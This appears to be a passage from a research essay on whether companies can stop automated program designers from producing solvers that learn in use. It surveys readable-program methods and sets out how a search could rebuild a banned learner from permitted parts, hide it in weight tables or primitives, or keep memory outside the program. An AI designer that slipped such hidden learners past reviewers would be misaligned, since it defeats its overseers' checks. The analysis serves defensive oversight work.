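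| Version | Lists | Text editing | Curve fitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned language and neural guide | 94% | 74% | 84% |
| Learned language only | 79% | 43% | 75% |
| Neural guide only | 35% | 33% | 38% |
| Neither | 37% | 4% | 37% |

In text editing, the average time per solved task also fell from 235 seconds to 29 with both parts in place. The language made more difference than the neural network in all three areas.

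However, the system only added operations to its starting language, so it could still write every program it could write at the beginning. It improved because useful programs became shorter and easier to find. This supports choosing operations that suit the job, but it isn't direct evidence that forbidding others helps. The best competition entry on the same text-editing problems solved 82.4% of them, using a different hand-made language for each problem. This hints that tighter languages help, although the entry also used a different search method.

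The curve-fitting tasks are the most similar to the parcel predictor. The starting language had only addition, multiplication and division, and the designer set the constants by gradient descent. Programs made from these operations can't store anything. The system built its new operations from the same parts, so programs that use them can't store anything either. The system still solved 84% of the new tasks, even though no solver written in this language could learn.

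## Requiring programs that people can read

A checker establishes only the property that somebody specified. A person reading the program might also notice something nobody had thought of, such as a learner in an unexpected form. A company could therefore require the designer to return only programs that people can read.

A program can be easy to read and still have properties that are hard to prove. For example, any programmer can read ten lines of code that go through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop at the first one that isn't the sum of two primes. But nobody knows whether the program ever stops, because the answer would settle Goldbach's conjecture, an open problem since 1742. Conversely, a checker may need only seconds to prove a fact about a program with hundreds of branches, too many for anyone to keep in mind at once.

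### Tests of readability

A person with unlimited time can work through almost any code, so a readability rule needs a test with a time limit. In one such test, a reviewer receives the program and some inputs and has to work out the outputs. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses a similar standard, called simulatability, which a program meets if people can carry out its computation themselves.

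Another test would measure more directly whether reviewers can find learners, which they must do to enforce a ban. The company could prepare 20 programs, hide a learner in 10 of them, and give each reviewer an hour per program to identify those 10. A reviewer who guesses would classify about half the programs correctly, so the company would want a score close to 20.

Researchers who build readable solvers rarely run tests like these. Verma, Murali and colleagues write in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2018) that interpretability is qualitative and hard to demonstrate by experiment. They describe their programs as readable by construction and print some of them, so readers have to judge the programs' readability from those examples.

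### Searching for short programs

Their system searches directly for readable controllers that drive a car in the racing simulator TORCS, setting the steering and acceleration from 29 sensors. A person first writes a sketch, a grammar that limits the search to a few conditions and a standard type of industrial control formula. The system then trains a neural network to drive and searches within the sketch for a program that imitates it. Because the program may steer into situations that never arose when the network drove, the system regularly lets the program drive, records what the network would have done in each situation, and adds this to the examples used for imitation.

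One of the resulting programs controls acceleration using only two sensors. If the car is within 0.001 units of the middle of the track, the program aims for an engine speed of 0.44, and otherwise for 0.40. It adds up three terms:

- 3.97 times the gap between the target and the latest engine speed
- 0.01 times the sum of the last five gaps
- 48.79 times the previous engine speed minus the latest one

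Suppose the car is in the middle and the last five readings were 0.36, 0.37, 0.38, 0.39 and 0.40. The terms are 0.159, 0.003 and −0.488, so the output is about −0.33, which is negative because the engine is already speeding up quickly. A reviewer with a pocket calculator could pass the prediction test on this program and could see all of its memory, which is five readings from one sensor. Like the thermostat with an integral term, the program adds up past errors, but only over those five readings, so it can't build up knowledge of a track.

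This readability made the car slower. On the easier of two tracks, the network averaged 54.27 seconds a lap and the program 61.56, or 13% longer. On the harder track, Aalborg, the network took 1:49.66 and the program 2:38.87, or 45% longer. Without the sketch, the search found no program within its 12-hour limit that could finish a race.

The program did better on four tracks that neither solver had practised on, finishing all of them while the network crashed on each. For some years researchers took results like this as evidence that programs generalise better than networks. Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, suspected that the program succeeded because it drove more slowly. They trained new networks with half the usual reward for forward speed. Only 13 of 30 learned to complete the easier track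 and 4 of 15 Aalborg, but most of these could also drive on the new tracks. On Aalborg they averaged 2:24 a lap, faster than the program.

Rajabpour and colleagues found something similar in five grid puzzles. A simple network given the same few observations as the programs, plus its own last action, did at least as well as the programs on large grids in all five. A company may therefore be able to get some of the benefits of a restricted language just by restricting the solver's observations.

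### Copying a network into a decision tree

A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about its inputs and ends in an action. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, which trains a tree to copy a neural network. As in the racing system, the copy plays, and the network supplies the correct action for each situation the copy reaches. VIPER also gives more weight to situations where a wrong action would do more harm, which keeps the trees small. For the video game Pong, its tree needed 769 nodes (questions and actions together) to play perfectly, while a method without the weighting needed 7,967.

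That tree matched the network's perfect score of 21. A tree with one question and two actions earned a perfect score at balancing a pole on a cart. Half-cheetah, a running robot, was harder. Its tree had 9,757 nodes and scored 4,014, about 4% below the network's 4,189.

The Pong tree is easy to verify. Bastani and colleagues measured how far the inputs could change before its action changed, taking under three seconds for each of five situations. For a neural network, a leading verifier took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of the situations and timed out after an hour on the fifth. However, the tree has 384 questions. A person can follow one decision from top to bottom, but predicting how the tree will play in general is harder. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* concludes that deep VIPER trees are explainable but not interpretable.

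A smaller tree, with 31 nodes, shows how reading and checking can work together. It got a perfect score in 50 trial games of a simplified Pong, but a verifier then found that if the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could swing back and forth and miss it. Because the tree was small, the researchers were able to see which action was wrong and correct it by adding a question at the top of the tree. The verifier then proved that the new tree never loses.

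None of these trees can learn in use, whether they have three nodes or 9,757, because a fixed tree stores nothing between decisions. Restricting the company's search space to fixed trees would therefore exclude online learning, whether or not anyone can read the resulting program.

### Networks that convert to code

Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, trained transformers that a simple procedure can convert into Python programs. Each part of the network may only read a few named variables and write a new one. Attention either copies a value from one position or counts matches, and the other layers act as lookup tables. Early in training, the network can mix several options when choosing, for example, which variable to read, but training gradually forces it to settle on one. They report that the programs did about as well as ordinary transformers of similar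 size on tasks such as sorting, finding names in text and classifying sentences.

A later audit, *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (Lee, Oozeer and Quirke, 2026), is less favourable. It counted an answer as correct only if every part was right. On addition, the best baseline program got 75.12% of individual symbols right but only 2.73% of complete answers. Better training examples and other changes raised the share of complete answers that were right to 76.30%. On sorting, the best baseline program got every answer right.

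They also found that forcing the network to pick one option instead of mixing several can greatly reduce accuracy. Partway through training, one addition network got 90.50% of complete answers right while it could still mix options. The Python program extracted from it at that point got only 14.16% of the answer digits right.

Reading the code helped explain some failures. One program had to replace each number in a list with how often it appears. It got a perfect score on its test examples, but given a list of seven 4s, it replaced each 4 with 6 instead of 7. Its code counted to seven correctly, but the program then chose its answer from the column headings of a table of weights, which stopped at 6 because no training example had needed a 7. A reviewer who skipped the table would have missed the fault. After Lee and colleagues added examples with larger counts, five retrained networks gave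 the right answer for all 335,922 possible inputs of up to seven numbers.

Reading the program was less successful for a harder task, ranking numbers by how often they appear. The researchers could trace a particular mistake to a correct count that had the wrong effect on the final scores, but they could not work out the program's whole method.

One of the programs that Friedman and colleagues published is a learner. Its input is a series of letters, each followed by a number, and when a letter repeats, the program outputs the number that followed it before. For example, after "a 1 b 3 a" it outputs 1. The pairings can differ in every input, so the program learns them from its prompt while its parameters stay fixed. Its Python code consists mainly of two lists of matching rules, such as "from position 4, look at position 3". A reviewer who only looked for a line that changes a coefficient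 would approve the program, although working through both lists would reveal the method.

Another approach starts from an ordinary transformer. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) prove in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* that any transformer of a common type has a program with exactly the same behaviour, provided each step that rescales its internal numbers is exactly equivalent to a linear one. In their experiments, they require this to be only approximately true. The program's length grows exponentially with the size of the network, so it is usually too long for people to read. A rule that solvers must be written as code may therefore exclude very little unless it also limits the code's length.

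Huang and colleagues then shorten the program by removing parts that barely affect the output. They accept the result if it gives the same answers as the network on at least 90% of inputs. The method often produced short, readable programs from small networks that could handle longer inputs than they had trained on, but it failed for networks that couldn't. Even a successful program may not describe what the network does on the remaining inputs, so a company that wants the benefit of reading the program should use it instead of the network.

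### Networks with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried to make networks readable without turning them into code. They trained models to predict Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers removed as much of the model as they could without hurting its performance on that task. The circuit that remained was about 16 times smaller than the one from an ordinary model that predicted text equally well.

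One circuit with nine connections selects a single or double quotation mark to close a piece of quoted text. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another distinguishes the two kinds, and an attention step carries this information to the end of the text.

A circuit for closing brackets passed a version of the prediction test. Gao and colleagues saw that the circuit detects whether one list is inside another by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over the whole text. They predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets, and it did. Long lists caused the same error in ordinary models of similar ability.

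The models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary ones, both to train and to run, and the researchers don't expect them ever to match the most capable systems. Reading them is also slow. Gao and colleagues spent about a day on each of three circuits, chosen because they looked simple. Even a person who could read 1,000 connections a day would need more than 27 years to read a model with ten million.

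Automation could speed this up. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) had a language model write a short rule for when each of a sample of weights matters. They tested each rule on new text by removing the weight everywhere except where the rule applied. The rules were reliable for 15% of the non-zero weights in OpenAI's sparse model, compared with 0.4% in an ordinary model. Most of the sparse model's non-zero weights still lack a reliable rule, and knowing when a weight matters is only part of knowing what it does.

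### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

Automated designers can also write ordinary code on a large scale. *SeaEvo* credits Google DeepMind's FunSearch (2023) with establishing the method of pairing a language model with an automatic evaluator, and describes AlphaEvolve (2025) as extending that method to whole codebases.

In FunSearch, people write the evaluator and the outline of a program, and the language model rewrites one function within that outline. One task was the cap set problem, which is to find the largest set of points in a certain kind of grid with no three on a line. The outline adds points one at a time, and the search changes only the function that determines which point to try next. The system runs each version under limits on time and memory, discards those that fail, and scores the others by how many points they place. In eight dimensions it found a set of 512 points, beating the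 previous record of 496. The functions were short enough for mathematicians to study. In a related problem, they noticed a symmetry in the code, restricted the search to solutions with that symmetry, and got better results.

AlphaEvolve can change much more. People mark the blocks of code that it may rewrite, and candidates usually have to pass tests that need little computation before they get more demanding ones. One result was a short formula for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which recovers about 0.7% of the company's computing resources. Google preferred it to a neural network solution partly because engineers could understand and debug it. Another result was a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications instead of 49. AlphaEvolve found it by improving a program that searches for such methods by gradient descent, so the code visibly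 contained an optimiser, which the researchers had put there at the start.

These results show that program search can find useful solutions that people can read, particularly when the editable part is kept small. But *SeaEvo* notes that evolved programs can run to hundreds of lines, and that programs with similar code may not share the same idea. In its method, the language model writes a short description of each program's strategy. This could help a reviewer, but the score depends only on how the program performs, so omitting a learner from the description doesn't lower the candidate's score.

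### The dispute over accuracy

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in an influential 2019 paper that people often don't have to give up accuracy to get interpretability. Her claim is about structured data, that is, tables in which each column has a natural meaning, such as age or weight. For example, a list of three rules about age, sex and previous offences is about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial system that US courts have used to predict whether defendants will reoffend. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid reported in 2018 that a simple formula with two inputs, age and number of previous convictions, also did as well as COMPAS. Both were right about two-thirds of the time.

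These examples may be easy cases, since nobody can predict reoffending very well. In 2022, Léo Grinsztajn, Edouard Oyallon and Gaël Varoquaux compared methods on many medium-sized tables and found that combinations of many decision trees generally beat neural networks. This supports Rudin's view that structured data rarely needs a neural network, but it doesn't show that readable models are best, because nobody can read hundreds of trees together.

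Chaudhuri, in *Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis*, takes the more conventional view that interpretability often conflicts with performance. He writes that linear formulas and shallow trees perform poorly on complex tasks, and recommends short programs in a well-chosen language instead. His example is a program that decides whether one laboratory mouse is sniffing another. It checks whether the mice are close together and, if they aren't, whether their accelerations are similar. It scores only slightly below a recurrent network.

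The measured costs vary a great deal from task to task:

| Task | Readable or tree-based solver | Neural network | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier race track, lap time | 61.56 seconds | 54.27 seconds | Verma and colleagues |
| Aalborg, lap time | 158.87 seconds | 109.66 seconds | Verma and colleagues |
| Pole on a cart, reward | 200 | 200 | Bastani and colleagues |
| Pong, points | 21 | 21 | Bastani and colleagues |
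| Half-cheetah, reward | 4,014 | 4,189 | Bastani and colleagues |
| Mouse sniffing, accuracy | 0.87 | 0.89 | Chaudhuri |

The table probably understates how much worse solvers perform when they must be readable, since the Pong and half-cheetah trees are too big to read as a whole. It also compares readable solvers with networks mostly from 2018, rather than with the best that anyone could build now.

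In all six tasks, the readable solver used quantities that were already meaningful, such as positions and speeds. The Pong tree, for instance, used the ball's position and speed, which other software had extracted from the images. Photographs and ordinary text are harder because one pixel means almost nothing, and a word's meaning depends on the words around it. A solver has to combine thousands of these inputs before a short rule can use them, and nobody knows how to write that step briefly. According to *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, recent readable systems for video games rely on a neural network to find the objects on the screen.

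The courier company is well placed to use a readable formula because its ten measurements are structured data. It can estimate how much accuracy it would lose by comparing its best readable formula with its best unreadable model on last month's deliveries. If it also wants to read addresses from photographs, it could use a frozen network that outputs only a postcode, and pass that postcode to the readable formula.

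### What a reader can catch

In a short program, an online learner is fairly easy to spot. The self-correcting parcel formula, unlike the fixed one, has a line that adds something to each coefficient after a delivery. A reviewer who knows to look for stored values that affect later predictions should find that line within minutes.

It is much harder to tell what a program does when its behaviour depends on a table of numbers. A few lines of code can run a recurrent network, but a network with 256 numbers in its state has about 68,000 weights. With the same code, one set of weights might make the network keep a running average, and another might make it carry out a general learning rule. A requirement for readable code therefore needs a limit on numeric tables too, or the designer can put the learner in the table.

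Short code can also hide a learner behind a single name. Chaudhuri points out that reading a program requires understanding the primitives in its language. If a primitive sends the parcel's details to a language model and returns its answer, a one-line program can contain a very general learner. Reviewers have to examine every primitive, but only once for each language.

Reviewers will also make mistakes. If the company sends them every high-scoring candidate and they miss one hidden learner in 20, they will approve about five out of 100 candidates that contain one. The company can reduce this risk by automatically rejecting any program that keeps state, exceeds a set length or contains a large table before people review the rest.

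A checker can't settle questions about meaning from the code, so people are still needed for those. If somebody replaced one of the ten measurements with the depot's recent average delay, a reviewer who saw an input called "average delay this week" would notice the change, provided whoever named the input did so honestly.

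## Whether designers rebuild learners from permitted parts

A designer barred from proposing a learner directly might still assemble one from operations that the company allows. It will do so only if the remaining primitives can express the learner, the search can reach it, and the score rewards it. The company can therefore prevent the workaround by making sure that at least one of these conditions fails.

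### What a learner needs

Suppose the company removes every operation whose name suggests learning, such as "fit", "train" and "update". It keeps addition, multiplication and a store operation, which writes a number to memory that lasts from one parcel to the next. The designer can still rebuild the self-correction for the earlier parcel, which travelled 400 kilometres and took 34 hours instead of the predicted 30:

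1. Multiply the prediction by −1 and add the actual time, which gives an error of 4.
2. Multiply the error by the step size of one millionth, which gives 0.000004.
3. Multiply that by the distance, which gives 0.0016.
4. Add the result to the old coefficient of 0.05 and store the new one, 0.0516.

The same steps work for the other nine measurements. A reviewer who approved primitives one at a time would have no reason to reject any of these.

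Multiplication isn't essential either. A program could store one number, add it to every prediction, raise it by 0.1 hours whenever a parcel takes longer than predicted, and lower it by 0.1 hours whenever one takes less. If every delivery suddenly takes four hours longer, the number rises by four hours over the next 40 parcels.

A minimal learner therefore needs writable memory, a way to change its contents, and feedback, meaning any signal that carries information about how well the program is doing. Arithmetic can change the memory, and a parcel predictor can't work without it, so a ban has to remove the memory or the feedback.

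The program may still get feedback even if the company stops giving it actual delivery times. If the ten measurements include the lorry's number and the time of dispatch, a program with memory can notice that lorry 12 left on Monday at 8:00 and again on Tuesday at 16:00, so its round trip took at most 32 hours. This is a crude measure of how deliveries are going, and it is hard to remove because the program may need the lorry numbers and dispatch times for its job.

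A network can do far more with the same ingredients. The recurrent networks in RL² learned to play new bandits while their weights stayed fixed. Kirsch and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Meta Learning Backpropagation And Improving It*, went further and got a network with fixed parameters to carry out backpropagation. They took an ordinary neural network and replaced each weight with a tiny recurrent network. The tiny networks share about 2,400 parameters, but each has its own state, and the states total about 257,200 numbers. They trained the shared parameters so that each tiny network would keep a weight in its state, use it to process incoming signals, and, when an error signal came back, change it as backpropagation would.

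With its shared parameters fixed, the system then learned to recognise handwritten digits with 90% accuracy. It also reached 80% on pictures of clothing, although the researchers had trained those parameters only on digits. Ordinary gradient descent did better.

In a second experiment, Kirsch and Schmidhuber used evolution to find a learning rule, without specifying backpropagation. They searched for parameters that made few errors over a run of 500 digit images, with each run starting from a random state. The resulting rule learned faster at first than gradient descent, by quickly associating each new image with its label. It also worked on problems unlike anything in its training, such as deciding whether a list of numbers has a positive or negative sum.

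Freezing parameters would not stop this system, but limiting memory would. At four bytes each, its states take up about a megabyte, which is 10,000 times the 100 bytes considered earlier. Kirsch's doctoral thesis, *Automating AI Research* (2025), names memory capacity as a crucial ingredient in networks that learn generally from their inputs. Removing the error signal would also stop the system, because it would have nothing to learn from.

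### Universal computers from simple parts

Even a very small vocabulary can leave learners possible to write, because a single instruction can be enough for a universal computer, one that can run any program given enough time and memory. One such instruction is SUBLEQ, which refers to three places, A, B and C. It subtracts the number at A from the number at B and stores the result at B. If the result is zero or less, the program jumps to instruction C. Otherwise it goes on to the next instruction.

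This is enough for addition. Suppose one cell holds 4, another holds 30 and a spare cell holds 0. Subtracting the first cell from the spare one leaves −4 there, and subtracting the spare cell from the second leaves 30 − (−4) = 34. Both instructions name the next line as their jump target, so that line runs next whether or not they jump. Multiplication is repeated addition, which the program can do by jumping back to earlier lines. With these operations the designer can write the correction rule, although the program will be much longer.

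Giannou, Rajput and colleagues (2023), in *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers*, built a transformer whose input contains a program, some data and a scratch area. The network carries out one instruction, and its output becomes its next input. However long the program is, nine layers are enough for a SUBLEQ computer, and 13 are enough to train a neural network by gradient descent. The construction does not depend on attention, since *Looped ReLU MLPs May Be All You Need as Practical Programmable Computers* (2024) implements the SUBLEQ instruction in a simpler kind of network with 23 layers.

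Giannou and colleagues chose their weights by hand, and they warn that this has nothing in common with how developers train real language models. Their result shows that suitable weights exist, but leaves open whether a search would ever find them.

It does matter for inspection. *Loom* (2026), a later design with 22 instructions, uses the same weights for every program and stores the program in its state. Someone who read every weight would therefore learn that the network is a computer, but not which program it was running.

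These networks get their power from the loop, because a network that runs only once does a fixed amount of work. A company can create a loop without noticing. If the parcel program runs 500 times a day and each run can read what the last one stored, the runs form a loop even if the programming language forbids loops. Banning loops therefore has little effect on learning unless the company also erases the program's memory between runs.

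### How a search gets there

Designers differ greatly in how easily they can reach a learner. AutoML-Zero found learners by random mutation, but it had to test a vast number of programs. A restriction can make a learner easier to find if it leaves the necessary operations in place. The four steps above use six operations. As calculated earlier, cutting a vocabulary from 65 operations to ten reduces the number of sequences of that length by a factor of about 75,000. If the ten still include addition, multiplication and storage, a random sequence is more likely to be the correction rule by the same factor.

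Blind evolution can also build the learner in steps. A stored number that follows the average error is useful by itself. Correcting the distance coefficient then helps a little more, and so on through the ten coefficients.

A language model can write a complete learning rule in one step, and it can use "multiply" and "store" as easily as "update". Removing named learning operations therefore hardly hinders it, though it does hinder a designer that mutates code at random and needs a gradual path to the rule.

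*Barbarians at the Gate* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest published case of a search adding learning that nobody had requested. The team used OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, to search for programs that run computing jobs more cheaply. Cloud companies rent out spare machines, called spot instances, for 60% to 90% less than the usual price, but may take them back at any moment, and switching to a new machine takes time. The program must repeatedly choose whether to use a spot instance, pay full price or wait. The score was the average saving, and a program that missed any deadline was invalid.

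The search started from a fixed rule of using spot instances until a deadline was at risk. During the first 90 rounds, it added a record of how often spot instances had recently been available. By round 180, the program was adjusting its safety margins based on that record. The best program, from round 389, classified recent conditions as stable, moderate or unstable, and took more risks when they were stable. It saved 7% more on average than the best published method. The search took five hours and cost less than $20.

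Cheng and colleagues write that this program "adaptively learns" from recent availability, which seems fair. Their stated objective covered cost and deadlines but not learning. However, the language models received availability statistics with each score, and these or the prompt's wording may have suggested the idea. The program's only feedback was whether a spot instance was available, and removing that feedback would have made the job impossible.

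The same study produced a second example, in a version where jobs can move between regions. The evolved program tries other regions when there is time to spare and stores information about them for later decisions, so it gathers its own data, as a bandit algorithm does. It cut costs by 26% compared with a simpler policy that tried the regions in turn.

Both learners are narrow, because a record of whether machines were available can teach a program little about anything except machine availability. A ban on general learning components would therefore allow these programs, but a ban on keeping state would rule them out.

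*Hyperagents* offers a weaker example. Its starting program was deliberately simple, and the component that makes edits was told to modify any part of the code. *Hyperagents* reports that the system added a persistent memory and a way to track its own performance, and that these helped it improve programs for a different task. But the researchers had asked for a system that improves itself, and memory is an obvious way to do that.

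Adaptation was an explicit goal of other recent searches for adaptive programs. *PINNMorph* (2026), for instance, evolves rules for adjusting a neural network during its training. No published search from 2025 or 2026 appears to have produced a general learner for a narrow task that didn't require one. This is weak reassurance, because few researchers check evolved programs for learning, and most publish only their best programs.

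### Searches that add their own primitives

Some designers extend their own vocabulary. Ellis and colleagues built a system that turns code shared by its solutions into new operations. In their list-processing experiment, it created 38 operations, including a rediscovered version of "filter", a standard operation that keeps only the items meeting some condition. New operations could also use earlier ones.

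These abbreviations don't let the system write any new programs, but they make longer programs practical to find. *AbstractBeam* (Zenkner, Dierkes and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of doubling the even numbers in a list and dropping the odd ones, using five operations and four constants. The solution has eight parts, so an exhaustive search must consider 9⁸, or about 43 million, candidates. Adding an operation for going through a whole list shortens the solution to five parts, so even with ten choices for each part, there are only 10⁵, or 100,000, candidates.

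The same thing could happen to a learner. AbstractBeam adds a piece of code to the vocabulary once it has appeared in the solutions to at least two tasks. Suppose the company runs a search like this for each of its 100 depots, and the correction rule appears in two of the resulting programs. The rule then becomes a single operation that every later search can use to include a learner, even though the company approved only the original vocabulary.

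The company can solve this problem by expanding a finished program back into the original operations before checking it, since each new operation is only an abbreviation. If the original vocabulary includes storage, reviewers should examine each new operation before allowing later searches to use it.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

*Nearest unblocked strategy*, an essay on AI alignment, explains why an optimiser might find a substitute for whatever people forbid. If they forbid the best-scoring option, the next best may be a very similar one that is still allowed. For example, an AI that is supposed to make people happy but is forbidden to give them heroin is likely to find another drug or trick with almost the same effect. The essay compares this with businesses that respond to a new law by doing whatever is closest to their old practice but still technically legal.

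Suppose the self-correcting parcel formula misses by 2.2 hours on average, and the company forbids changes to coefficients. The designer returns a fixed formula plus the average of recent errors, which misses by 2.3. The company then forbids keeping state between runs, so the designer returns a program that looks up each depot's recent delays in the company's database, which misses by 2.4. When the company allows only the ten measurements as inputs, the best program misses by 3.0. The first two bans raised the error by only 0.1 hours each because the replacement programs still learned from recent data.

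One of the essay's three conditions for the problem to keep coming back is that the search still uses the criterion that favoured the forbidden option. The parcel designer meets this condition because it still scores programs by average error.

Another is that the space contains too many close substitutes for people to list. In tic-tac-toe, people can forbid the centre square and check that no other square has the same strategic value. But nobody can list all the ways to store a number in a general programming language. A language with only addition and multiplication of the ten measurements and fixed constants is more like tic-tac-toe, because it has no way to store anything.

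The last condition is that the system lacks a complete definition of what people want. The company wants accurate predictions from a program that doesn't learn, but the score measures only accuracy.

The essay recommends letting AI systems choose only from a list of approved strategies, rather than forbidding some strategies and allowing all others. A restricted vocabulary lists approved parts rather than approved strategies. Addition, multiplication and storage can each be acceptable even when the strategy they form together is not. The recommendation therefore supports a restricted search space only if people have checked what the parts can do in combination.

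A good objection to applying this argument to learners is that the search will favor them only if learning improves the score. Kirsch writes in his thesis that learning requires an environment that is unknown or that changes. If the designer tests each program on past parcels in random order and clears its memory after each parcel, a learner has no advantage. When AutoML-Zero had only one teacher to copy, it wrote the answer into the program as constants, as this objection predicts.

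The scheduling studies also fit the objection. Spot instances come and go unpredictably, and the design search for that task added learning. *Let the Barbarians In* (2025), a follow-up to the study by Cheng and colleagues, describes a design search for a program that orders database transactions when it knows all of them in advance. The best program finished the work in 60% less time than a simple greedy method by trying many orderings and improving the most promising ones, without any learning. These are only two tasks, but in both the design search added the kind of component that could improve the program's score.

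The objection has two limits. First, the company may need a score that rewards learning, because it wants the score to reflect real use. If roads change during the year, testing parcels in random order hides the harm that the changes do to a fixed formula. Testing them in chronological order reveals the harm, but also gives the designer a reason to build a learner. Second, the designer might add a learner even if the score doesn't reward learning. A language model might include a correction rule because much of the prediction code in its training text contains one. If the rule makes no difference during testing, the score gives the designer no reason to remove it, and it could start to make a difference after release. A small penalty for length would help, because unlike a penalty for learning, it wouldn't have to outweigh a gain in accuracy.

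### The restrictions in combination

Some restrictions take away a learner's memory or feedback, while others only make the learner smaller, slower or easier to notice. In the table, the program receives a record of each completed delivery and may keep data between parcels, unless a rule prevents it.

| Restrictions on the parcel program | Memory | Feedback | What can still learn |
|---|---|---|---|
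| Frozen coefficients | Yes | Yes | A running average of recent errors |
| Frozen coefficients and no self-modification | Yes | Yes | The same average |
| Both, plus a cap of 25 operations | Yes | Yes | The same average |
| All of these, plus readable code | Yes | Yes | The same average, if a reviewer misses or accepts it |
| No actual delivery times | Yes | Indirect | A program that times the lorries' round trips |
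| No state between runs | Only in the input | Only in the input | A frozen language model with past deliveries in its prompt |
| Answer depends only on the ten current measurements | No | No | Nothing, as long as the measurements keep their meaning |

The first four rows show that adding restrictions doesn't necessarily add much protection. A company could adopt a freeze, a ban on self-modification, a compute cap and a readability rule, and still receive a program that learns from its errors. The running average is allowed because it changes no coefficient and no code. If the program updates the average by adding a fraction of each new error, it uses 23 operations per parcel, including the prediction.

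A compute cap by itself mostly slows a learner down. Suppose the program may use 25 operations per parcel and store 100 bytes, and each run includes a record of one completed delivery with the program's old prediction. The new prediction takes 19 operations, and correcting one coefficient takes four. The last two operations update a counter that selects the next coefficient, adding one each time and starting again after ten. The program therefore corrects only one of its ten coefficients per parcel. It learns at a tenth of the speed, but at 500 parcels a day each coefficient still gets 50 corrections. The coefficients and the counter take up 88 bytes, which is within the storage limit.

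The rule in the last row makes two of the other restrictions almost unnecessary while the program is in use. If stored data can't affect an answer, neither can a changed coefficient or saved new code. The program also can't learn much within a single run, however much computing it does, because ten numbers about one parcel contain no examples to learn from.

For a job that needs memory, such as choosing the fastest of three routes, the company can only limit how much the program remembers. This restricts how much the program can store at once, but not the range of subjects it could learn about. Kirsch and Schmidhuber's system needed only 2,400 fixed numbers for its learning rule, and the other 257,200 for what it learned. If a 100-byte limit covers only writable memory, the designer could store a very general learning rule in read-only parameters. The rule could then learn any task whose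 solution fits in 100 bytes. A formula with 12 coefficients would fit, but a neural network of useful size would not.

### Routes outside the program

All these rules describe what happens inside the program, but a learner can keep its memory elsewhere. *HEMO* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which language models design parts of optimisation algorithms. The system saves the result of every candidate it tries in a set of files, and later versions of the search code look through these files for useful experience. *Dream-COP* (2026) instead puts what the system learns into a separate program, which decides which candidate algorithms to develop further and when to stop. Each search produces new records for improving that program, while the language model's weights stay fixed. Researchers built the outside memory into both systems, so neither shows that a designer would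 invent one itself.

They do show that the language model's fixed weights reveal little about whether the whole system learns. As with written notes, the company has to look for any path from what the parcel program can write to what it can read. A log file that only engineers read is harmless, but if the program can read even the log's size, it has a memory. The path can also be indirect. For example, another program might summarise the parcel program's comments on customer records overnight, and the parcel program might read that summary the next day.

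A call to an online language model is worse than a file, because it can supply both the memory and the learning rule. It also lets a program gain abilities despite a ban on self-modification, just as people who can't edit their own brains can use calculators. This is another reason to block the program's network access.

Some programs could in theory use the physical world as memory. If depots load lorries in order of predicted delivery time, today's predictions affect when parcels leave, and those dispatch times are among tomorrow's inputs. Scoring programs on a recording of last year's deliveries gives this trick no advantage, because the recorded dispatch times stay the same whatever a program predicts. Testing candidates at working depots would remove that protection, because their predictions would then affect the dispatch times.
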